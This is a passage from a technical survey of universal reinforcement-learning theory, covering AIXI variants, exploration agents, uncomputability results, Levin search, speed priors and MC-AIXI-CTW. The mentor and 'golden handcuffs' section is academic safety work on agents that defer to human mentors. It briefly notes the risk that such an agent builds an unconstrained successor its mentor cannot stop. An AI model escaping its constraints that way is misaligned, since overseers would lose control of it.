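This argument can fail if the policy is random. If the policy explores with probability 1/t at step t, its expected loss from exploring shrinks to zero, yet it explores infinitely often with probability 1. A designer of environments therefore cannot choose a fixed step T after which it is safe to hide a reward.

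Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can simulate the policy and reward only the actions it does not take. Under the discount 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. An agent's horizon under this discount grows in proportion to its age, so at step t it may need to explore for another t steps to find a hidden reward, and it cannot do this often enough and still be weakly optimal.

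For geometric discounting, there is a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments, though it is uncomputable. It acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits its history. At step k, it also starts a burst of about log k random actions with probability 1/k. In the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts of at most 20 steps each. The bursts grow longer with time, so they eventually exceed the length of any fixed sequence of actions that might lead to a reward.

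### BayesExp: exploring for information

Random bursts of exploration waste time on things the agent already knows. BayesExp, a later agent by Lattimore and Hutter, explores only when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before exploring. When BayesExp explores, it follows the policy it expects to be most informative for a burst of steps. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. The threshold falls over time and the bursts get longer.

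This works because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. An agent that could be in any of 1,024 equally likely environments has 10 bits to gain, so it can expect at most 100 exploration bursts that are each expected to yield at least a tenth of a bit. BayesExp's bursts therefore become rare, and between them its predictions are nearly right for every course of action. It is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than the number of time steps elapsed.

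### Thompson sampling: acting on one guess

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing among uncertain options. An agent using it draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again, with no separate exploration phase. An effective horizon is long enough to cover nearly all of the discount's weight.

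Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and follows the policy that is best in that environment. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what the best policy for it does. When the agent draws an environment that wrongly predicts more reward from another policy, it tests the prediction by following that policy.

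Exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A sufficiently impatient Bayesian agent always plays the first machine, and over 1,000 steps it loses only 1 in total compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 bad machines on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 even if it tries each only once. After that it gains 0.001 per step on the Bayesian agent, so it needs about half a million steps to catch up.

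Leike and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, defined as the total undiscounted reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable and the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step t can switch to the best policy and do almost as well from then on as if it had followed that policy from the start.

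Even a temporary setback can violate the recoverability condition. Suppose a mistake sends a robot on a 50-step walk without reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses about 40 percent of its value no matter how late the mistake happens, so the environment is not recoverable. If the horizon keeps growing, the fraction of value lost to the same walk shrinks.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to plans based on guesses about the environment. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a two-step detour might lead to a higher reward from some unknown time onward. In the true environment it never does, but no finite experience rules this out, so the agent keeps trying the detour. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent carries on with its plan. With a discount of 0.9, its policy's value is then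 at least 0.045 below the optimal value, and this happens infinitely often.

### Inq: exploring without commitment

Whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, remained open until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to maximize expected information gain. At each step, it follows a given m-step expedition with probability

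min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain },

where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition, so it never has to finish a long one. At each step of a three-step expedition, it decides to follow the expedition with probability at most 1/36, so it does so all three times with probability at most 1 in 46,656. This is inefficient, but it keeps the expected loss from exploring low at every step.

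The proof again uses the fact that there is only a finite amount of information to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. This can happen only if even the most informative expeditions stop being informative, which means that Inq correctly predicts the results of every plan of a given length. It can then choose the best plan. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal. Strong optimality is also impossible for any computable agent.

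They also tested approximations of the three agents on grids with one hidden reward dispenser, averaging over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling, which often picked a hypothesis that placed the dispenser too far away for its six-step planner to reach, and then moved at random. These grids contain no traps, so the tests measure only how quickly the agents search.

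### Self-AIXI and AIQI

AIXI and the agents above plan by searching through possible futures. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead. It maintains one mixture over environments and another over policies. It estimates the reward it would get from each available action if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

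Kim and Lee agree with Cole Wyeth's criticism that the original optimality proof made unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability. The gap then eventually stays below a limit that depends on this probability. Meulemans and colleagues build on the same idea of self-prediction.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee went further with AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no model of the environment at all. It is the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. At each step, AIQI does the following:

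1. For each action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The prediction is a probability distribution over M possible levels of reward.
2. It averages over these levels to get one number per action.
3. It takes the action with the highest number with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random.

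The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture of many possible predictors, as in Solomonoff induction. AIQI learns the true total for a step only H steps later, so it keeps N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one records a total only every N steps. The predictor used at each step then always has complete data.

Kim and Lee assume a grain of truth, here meaning that AIQI's mixture includes the true distribution of its own future rewards. This is demanding because those rewards depend on AIQI's behavior, which depends on the mixture. Given this assumption, they prove that for any ε > 0, with the right settings, the gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. As AIQI's predictions of its own results become accurate, picking the action it predicts to be best loses only a little at each step, and discounting keeps the total loss small.

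For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the theorem allows at most one random action per 10,000 steps, and requires at least 10,000 reward levels and a horizon of 917 steps. With two actions to choose from, AIQI would make three particular unfavored choices in a row about once in eight trillion attempts. It would eventually discover a reward that depends on those choices, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that would take.

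AIQI also lacks AIXI's self-optimizing property. In this setting, the property means that if any policy can become optimal from a history that another policy produced, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee's counterexample is a game played in rounds. Starting a round with any action other than 1 always earns a reward of, say, 0.2. Playing action 1 throughout the round earns a reward of 1, but starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing. After starting with action 1, the policy that produced the history keeps playing it for the rest of the round only 10 percent of the time, so AIQI learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.1 and avoids it. AIXI instead learns the rules of the game, so it can plan to play action 1 throughout.

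Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI, using the same kind of predictor in both. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card version of poker, and a 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI for the same running time on all three tasks, because AIQI does not search through possible futures. Comparing them at equal running time favors AIQI, since MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments set N equal to H, without the extra margin that the proof requires.

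### The cost of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will try every computable way of acting in it over m steps infinitely often, as long as the true environment does not let the agent's value approach the maximum. If the agent stopped trying one of these behaviors after 100 attempts, it would fail in an otherwise identical environment where the 101st attempt leads to heaven. A strongly optimal agent has to allow for that environment because it is computable.

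Some of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it at some point loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities. Nearly the same result applies to weakly optimal agents, and it applies to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even in environments that contain a heaven.

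The theorem does not limit how long an agent might do well first, but it does show that asymptotic optimality is a poor goal in a dangerous world. As a child, one coauthor wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great, although its prior may make it misjudge that risk.

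### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more that way. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee might still invent a dangerous plan of its own while maximizing reward.

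Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, addresses this by judging plans according to the worst of several plausible world models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) describes two guarantees for this agent: its performance eventually matches one mentor's, with no rate of convergence, and there is a limit on unprecedented events, which weakens as the environment gets more complex. The agent introduced in the 2026 paper has a simpler mechanism and stronger guarantees.

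Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the golden handcuffs agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for a large number L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It acts like AIXI until its expected value falls to −1 or below, and then a mentor takes over. With L = 999,999, a two-in-a-million chance of receiving −L forever is enough to bring in the mentor.

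The universal prior supplies such fears automatically. For any simple event that has never happened, there are short programs that match all past data and then pay −L forever once the event occurs. No experience can refute them while the event has not happened. This is the same kind of belief that makes a dogmatic agent stay put, but here it hands control to a mentor, who can act safely and provide new evidence. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never causes an event E before a mentor does if

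L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant. Each additional bit needed to describe a catastrophe therefore doubles the required L. An event with a 20-bit description needs an L of at least about a million, even if C is zero. The proven limit on how often the safety rule calls a mentor grows in proportion to L. For a 1,000-bit environment and a discount of 0.99, it is then about 70 billion steps.

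Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor starts a run of (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps with probability t^(−1/3), where γ is the discount. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any ε > 0, the number of steps in the first T at which the agent is at least ε worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The share of such steps therefore goes to zero, but slowly. With a discount of 0.99, the random runs would still take up about 70 percent of the agent's time around step one million, and about 4 percent around step one trillion.

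Both results assume that the agent's mixture includes the true environment and that real rewards are never negative. Safety also depends on mentors never causing a catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. The agent is uncomputable. It also avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so it cannot achieve anything simple to describe unless a mentor achieves it first. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

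## Uncomputability and versions with a time limit

No computer can run AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor or the golden handcuffs agent exactly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

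Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and choosing a next bit that it gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. Because of how each bit is chosen, the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. The program that prints the sequence has no loss, so the predictor's regret against it grows forever.

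Laplace's rule, for example, predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). To defeat it, we always choose the bit it makes less likely, and choose 1 when there is a tie. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is a simple alternation. We could mix Laplace's rule with a program that predicts alternation, but the mixture is also computable, so some other computable sequence defeats it.

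A mixture of all computable measures does learn every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, no program can compute that mixture.

### Why M escapes but its predictions do not

The same argument applies to ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return an answer for every input, and nothing else. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce such a list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever, because g can then be on the list and never return an answer when given its own number.

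Similarly, the diagonal argument does not apply to semimeasures, because they come from machines that may stop printing. M can therefore be one of the hypotheses it averages.

A predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), not just M(x). A program can approximate both the numerator and the denominator from below, but the ratio may rise or fall as the estimates improve. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg published a simpler proof in 2019.

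Suppose such a program existed. We could run it in parallel on strings of ones of every length until it showed, for one of them, that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns the sequence of all ones. We put a 0 after that string, then repeat the search with further ones after the 0. The result is a computable sequence on which M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. But on every computable sequence, the probability M gives the correct next bit converges to 1, so the program cannot exist.

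M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle, but its output doesn't show when they have. Someone who needs a prediction by a deadline has to stop the program and use its current guess. If a program decides when to stop, Putnam's argument applies again, as in Neth's dilemma. If no program can make that decision, it is hard to see how a person could follow the method.

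Counting limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods does not yield a universal method either. For each such predictor, Putnam's construction can use a device that answers halting questions to produce a limit-computable sequence on which the predictor fails. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and he is right if a method has to be something people can carry out.

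### How uncomputable AIXI is

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating "there exists" and "for every" quantifiers their definitions need in front of a condition that a program can check. Ordinary programs can solve the problems at the bottom, and each further level requires a hypothetical device that answers halting questions about the level below. The limit-computable problems, written Δ₂, are the highest in the hierarchy for which an ordinary program's successive guesses can converge to the answer.

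The table gives the main results from Leike and Hutter. An agent is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible.

| Object | Level | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a whole string | Σ₁ (lower semicomputable), not computable | Give estimates that only rise, with an unknown remaining gap |
| M's next-bit probabilities | Δ₂, not semicomputable | Give guesses that rise and fall but eventually settle |
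| Normalized M | Δ₂, not semicomputable | The same |
| AIXI, original discounted definition | At most Δ₄, and above Δ₂ for at least one reference machine | For that machine, no program's guesses always settle on a best action |
| AIXI, revised discounted definition | At most Δ₃, not computable | Unknown whether guesses can always settle on a best action |
| ε-optimal AIXI, revised definition | Δ₂ | Give guesses that settle on a nearly best action |

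Hutter wrote that a program could produce outputs that eventually converge to AIXI's action, but ties can prevent this. If two actions have exactly the same value, the program may switch between them forever as its estimates improve. Either action would do, but no finite computation can show that they are tied. An ε-optimal agent avoids this problem because it can stop comparing once the estimates are close enough. It gives up little value, since ε can also shrink toward zero over the agent's life.

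A second problem with the original definition was that it counted rewards only in futures that continue forever, while some semimeasures stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI would choose the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the 1. Under the original definition, even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit-computable on some reference machine.

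No version of AIXI is computable on any reference machine, and the proof resembles Putnam's. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. We could then write an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what this program does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI's mixture includes this environment with some weight, say one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior, so the value it expects from continuing to follow the program eventually falls below one in a million. The expected value of deviating is at least one in a million, because this environment would then give the maximum reward. AIXI would therefore deviate from the program that computes its actions, which is a contradiction.

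By contrast, an agent that knows a computable environment's true probabilities can compute ε-optimal actions if its discount is computable. So AIXI is hard to approximate mainly because of the universal prior, not because of planning.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable if it is to guide practical research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the analysis to agents that explore, and gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Limit computability is a modest requirement, though, because it doesn't require a computable bound on how long an approximation takes to reach a given accuracy. Anything with such a bound would be computable. M's predictions and ε-optimal AIXI are not computable, so they have no such bound.

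### Levin search

The alternative is to set limits on time and program length and look for the best method within them. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, does this for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring is an example, since anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. One way to organize this is in phases: in phase i, run every program of length l up to i for 2^(i−l) steps. If some program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search needs at most about

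2ˡ · t steps.

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps therefore takes about a billion steps to find, or about one second on a machine that executes a billion steps per second. A 60-bit program with the same running time would take more than 36,000 years. The search works without knowing in advance which program is right, but each extra bit of program length doubles the search time.

The method also depends on fast checking, so it does not suit reinforcement learning, where observing a policy's results does not show whether another policy would have done better.

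### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed both the need for fast checking and the factor of 2ˡ on running time. His algorithm starts with a slow program or formal specification that defines the correct answer for each input. It then runs three processes at once:

1. The first process uses 10 percent of the time to go through all mathematical proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program always gives the correct answer within a stated time bound, it adds the program and its bound to a list.
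2. The second process uses another 10 percent to calculate these time bounds for the current input, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
3. The third process uses the remaining 80 percent to run that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever the second process finds a better one. The algorithm stops when a run finishes.

For any program p with a provable time bound t(x), the total time on input x is at most

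5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where c and d depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Because its runs double in length, the last one may be up to twice as long as necessary, and the earlier runs together take about as long again. That gives a factor of 4, and dividing by the 80 percent share gives 5.

Matrix multiplication shows how strong this result is. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices, and Hutter cites one that takes on the order of n^2.81. If there is an undiscovered algorithm that takes on the order of n² log n steps and has a proof of correctness, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of 5 of that algorithm's time on large enough matrices.

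The restriction to provable programs is essential because some problems have no fastest program. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without proofs.

The algorithm is impractical because of the constant c, which covers the search for the proof and grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber reported in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the factor of 5 can be made arbitrarily close to 1. But he added that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe", and that both searches may be seen as academic exercises. Hutter called his paper a warning about notation that hides constants.

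### AIXItl

Hutter also built a version of AIXI with limits t on computing time per cycle and l on program length. His first idea was to restrict the mixture to environment models within these limits and plan as AIXI does. The resulting agent would do at least as well as any agent that plans by brute force with one of those models. He rejected this as uninteresting because a chess program that searches by brute force within a reasonable time plays very badly.

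AIXItl compares whole policies instead. Each candidate program outputs an action together with an estimate of the total reward it will go on to earn. A bad program could win by giving itself a huge estimate, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Before acting, it generates every string of a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind. It discards any programs longer than l bits.
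2. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that does not finish gets an estimate of 0. AIXItl then takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

Good candidates can still meet the proof requirement. AIXI's expected reward can be approximated from below if it is not divided by the total weight of the surviving programs. A candidate that stops this approximation early therefore has an estimate that is provably not too high, and longer running times bring the estimate closer to the best possible value.

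Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. If programs are limited to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each runs for at most a million steps, one action takes about 10³⁶ steps. A computer that executes 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years. The preparation takes even longer, because its time grows as 2 to the power of the proof length, and proofs about a program are usually much longer than the program.

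Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. He goes too far when he says, roughly, that this shows AIXItl is a solution to the problems of AI if any computable solution exists. His own list of limitations shows why. AIXItl ignores a program that chooses excellent actions if there is no short proof that they are good. It may also switch programs in every cycle, so a program has to continue plans that another one started. And because the estimates refer to AIXI's prior, AIXItl depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does.

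### The Gödel machine

AIXItl's search procedure never changes, even if it is wasteful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that can rewrite all its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. The program starts with an ordinary policy, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the program's hardware, its initial code, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment.

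The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Once it finds such a proof, the machine switches. Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal because keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite.

This optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much in such cases either, but people adopt many improvements after testing them, without a proof. In a complicated environment, a Gödel machine might never find a proof and would then keep its initial policy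 forever. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) presents the Gödel machine as the mathematically optimal form of the self-improvement that AI companies now discuss.

### Kt complexity and speed priors

Levin search treats length and time as interchangeable. A 10-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about as long to find as a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000. Levin's Kt complexity expresses this as a single cost in bits:

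Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂(running time of p) : p outputs x }.

For both programs, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is about 30 bits. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 30, no program that runs for more than 2³⁰ steps can have a lower total, so the search can stop after finitely many steps.

A speed prior is a version of M that gives less weight to slow programs. Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002, based on the phases of Levin search. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length l and running time t a weight of 2⁻²ˡ/t. They proposed a variant, S_Kt, with a weight of 2⁻ˡ/t. The 20-bit program above has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ under M, about 2⁻³⁰ under S_Kt and about 2⁻⁵⁰ under Schmidhuber's prior.

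| | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time | At most on the order of log n | At most on the order of log n |
| Random data from a source with polynomial-time probabilities | Proven bound on extra loss | No proven bound |
| Time to approximate, any string of n bits | At most doubly exponential in n | At most exponential in n |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | At most exponential | Polynomial |

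Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The penalty for such programs is small. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. Ignoring constants, M's total log loss on its output is at most 1,000 bits. After a million bits, S_Kt's total log loss is at most about 1,040 bits, because log₂ of n² is then about 40. For random sources, S_Kt satisfies the same bound as M, 2D + 2√(L·D), except that D grows like log n instead of staying fixed.

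No such bound has been proven for Schmidhuber's prior because the prior penalizes program length twice. A program that reproduces n coin flips has to contain about n bits, so the extra penalty grows with every flip. Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound is false for this prior.

A weaker form of Putnam's argument applies to S_Kt. Suppose a program could approximate S_Kt to within a small constant factor in polynomial time. Then the sequence in which each bit is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability would also take polynomial time to compute. S_Kt makes few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time, but a predictor based on the approximation would get every bit of this one wrong. So no such program exists, and a similar proof works for Schmidhuber's prior. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but one has to choose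 the time limit in advance, and it learns only sources within that limit.

### Is nature fast to compute?

Using a speed prior to predict the physical world assumes that nature is computable and probably also quick to compute. Hutter gives the chemistry of biological molecules as an example of an environment that is hard to compute. Some researchers favor speed priors as a defense against hostile hypotheses in the universal prior, but that does not make it more plausible that nature is quick to compute.

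A fixed time penalty does limited harm because enough data can outweigh it. For example, a simulation that takes 10³⁰ steps is penalized only about 100 bits more than a rule that takes one step. A penalty that grows as fast as the data is much worse. If computing the first n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, the time penalty is n bits, and the guarantee is no better than that of guessing by coin flip, even if the program is short.

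Quantum physics makes the choice of reference machine important again. The known general methods for exactly simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A speed prior on an ordinary reference machine would therefore penalize the hypothesis that a system exactly obeys quantum mechanics, roughly in proportion to the number of particles. Most of that penalty would disappear on a quantum reference machine. The invariance theorem does not remove this dependence on the machine, because it limits differences in program length, not in running time. It seems wrong to consider a physical theory less likely because our computers are slow at simulating it.

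Speed priors are easier to defend as a description of what predictors can use. A forecaster who cannot simulate the atmosphere exactly needs faster approximations, whatever the true laws are. But this is a reason to limit the forecaster's computing time, and penalizing slow hypotheses does not limit it.

### Information for observers with limited computing time

Pseudorandom generators from cryptography illustrate the difference. Such a generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe these generators exist but have not proved it. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string has low Kolmogorov and Kt complexity because a short, fast program prints it. S_Kt would learn to predict it after seeing enough bits to identify the seed, but an observer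 who does not know the seed and has a realistic amount of time can do no better than guess. Schmidhuber's prior has a polynomial running time on such a sequence, but that time includes a factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, which for the seed alone is more than 10¹⁵⁴.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information in a way that takes the observer's limits into account. They consider only models that can both generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the model P* that minimizes

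length(P) + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

where X is data from a random source. The second term is the expected log loss. For the chosen model, they call this loss the time-bounded entropy, and they call the model's length the epiplexity. The entropy measures what still looks random to the observer, and the epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can use.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has almost n bits of entropy and an epiplexity close to a constant. The output therefore counts as nearly pure noise, although its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. The result depends on treating the seed as random. If the seed were fixed, a model could contain it, because the definition limits the time needed to run a model but not the time needed to find one.

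An observer's best model can also be more complicated than the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited time needs only that rule, but one with limited time does better by also learning about the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which move across the grid in predictable ways. Solomonoff's prior favors the short rule in both cases. That rule is the right explanation, but an observer with limited time can't always use it to make predictions.

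The results proven so far are weaker than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the epiplexity of some sources of n-bit data grows at least as fast as log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20, and they note that some natural data appear to contain far more structure.

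## Programs built to approximate AIXI

AIXItl could need billions of years to choose one action, so a practical program has to give up much more of AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) presented the first computationally feasible agent based directly on AIXI's formula.

The agent MC-AIXI-CTW replaces each half of the AIXI formula with a method that requires less computation. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression method from 1995, and expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

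### Learning with context trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. It checks the last bit, then the one before it if needed, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. The tree might use three bits in some situations and only one in others.

CTW averages over all suffix trees up to a chosen depth D. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 677 of depth at most 4. At depth 32, the smallest that Veness and colleagues used, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. CTW can still compute the average exactly because all the trees are parts of one full tree and can share its counts. Each new bit changes only D + 1 nodes of that full tree.

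Each node s of the full tree stands for a context, such as "the last bit was 0", and counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the node gives a 1 the probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying these probabilities over all the bits seen in that context gives a number KT(s), named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. CTW then combines the nodes from the leaves upward:

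P(s) = ½ · KT(s) + ½ · P(s0) · P(s1).

At the maximum depth, P(s) equals KT(s). At shallower depths, ½ · KT(s) accounts for the trees that stop at s, and the rest of P(s) accounts for the trees that extend one bit further back. P at the root is the probability the mixture assigns to the whole sequence.

With D = 2 and the sequence 1001, the first two bits serve only as context. The third bit is a 0, and the bits before it, most recent first, are 0 and 1, so the update changes the root, node 0 and leaf 01. KT and P both become 1/2 at all three.

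The fourth bit is a 1, and it follows two 0s, so the update changes the root, node 0 and leaf 00. The root and node 0 have now each seen a 0 and then a 1, which gives KT = 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. Leaf 00 has seen only the 1, so its KT is 1/2. Node 1 has seen nothing, so its P is still 1. Then

P(0) = ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (1/2 · 1/2) = 3/16,

P(root) = ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (3/16 · 1) = 5/32.

The root went from 1/2 to 5/32, so the mixture had given the fourth bit a probability of 5/16 of being a 1. Averaging over the five trees separately gives the same total:

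| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Weight afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier bits | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| Looks one bit back | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Looks two bits back after a 0, one after a 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Looks two bits back after a 1, one after a 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Always looks two bits back | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The two trees that distinguish 00 from 01 gain weight, because different bits followed those contexts. A tree whose shape takes n bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(-n). CTW therefore gives more prior weight to small trees, much as AIXI does to short programs.

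To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits and keep a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The trees use the agent's actions as context but do not predict them, as in AIXI, where actions are inputs.

CTW is still used outside work on approximating AIXI. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses it to evaluate machine-generated text, and *bacontrees* (2026), a statistics package, includes it as a special case.

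### Planning by sampling futures

In the largest test task, a version of Pac-Man, each action and the percept that follows take up 26 bits, so looking four steps ahead involves up to 2¹⁰⁴ bit patterns, or about 2 × 10³¹. MC-AIXI-CTW typically samples 500 futures instead of checking them all.

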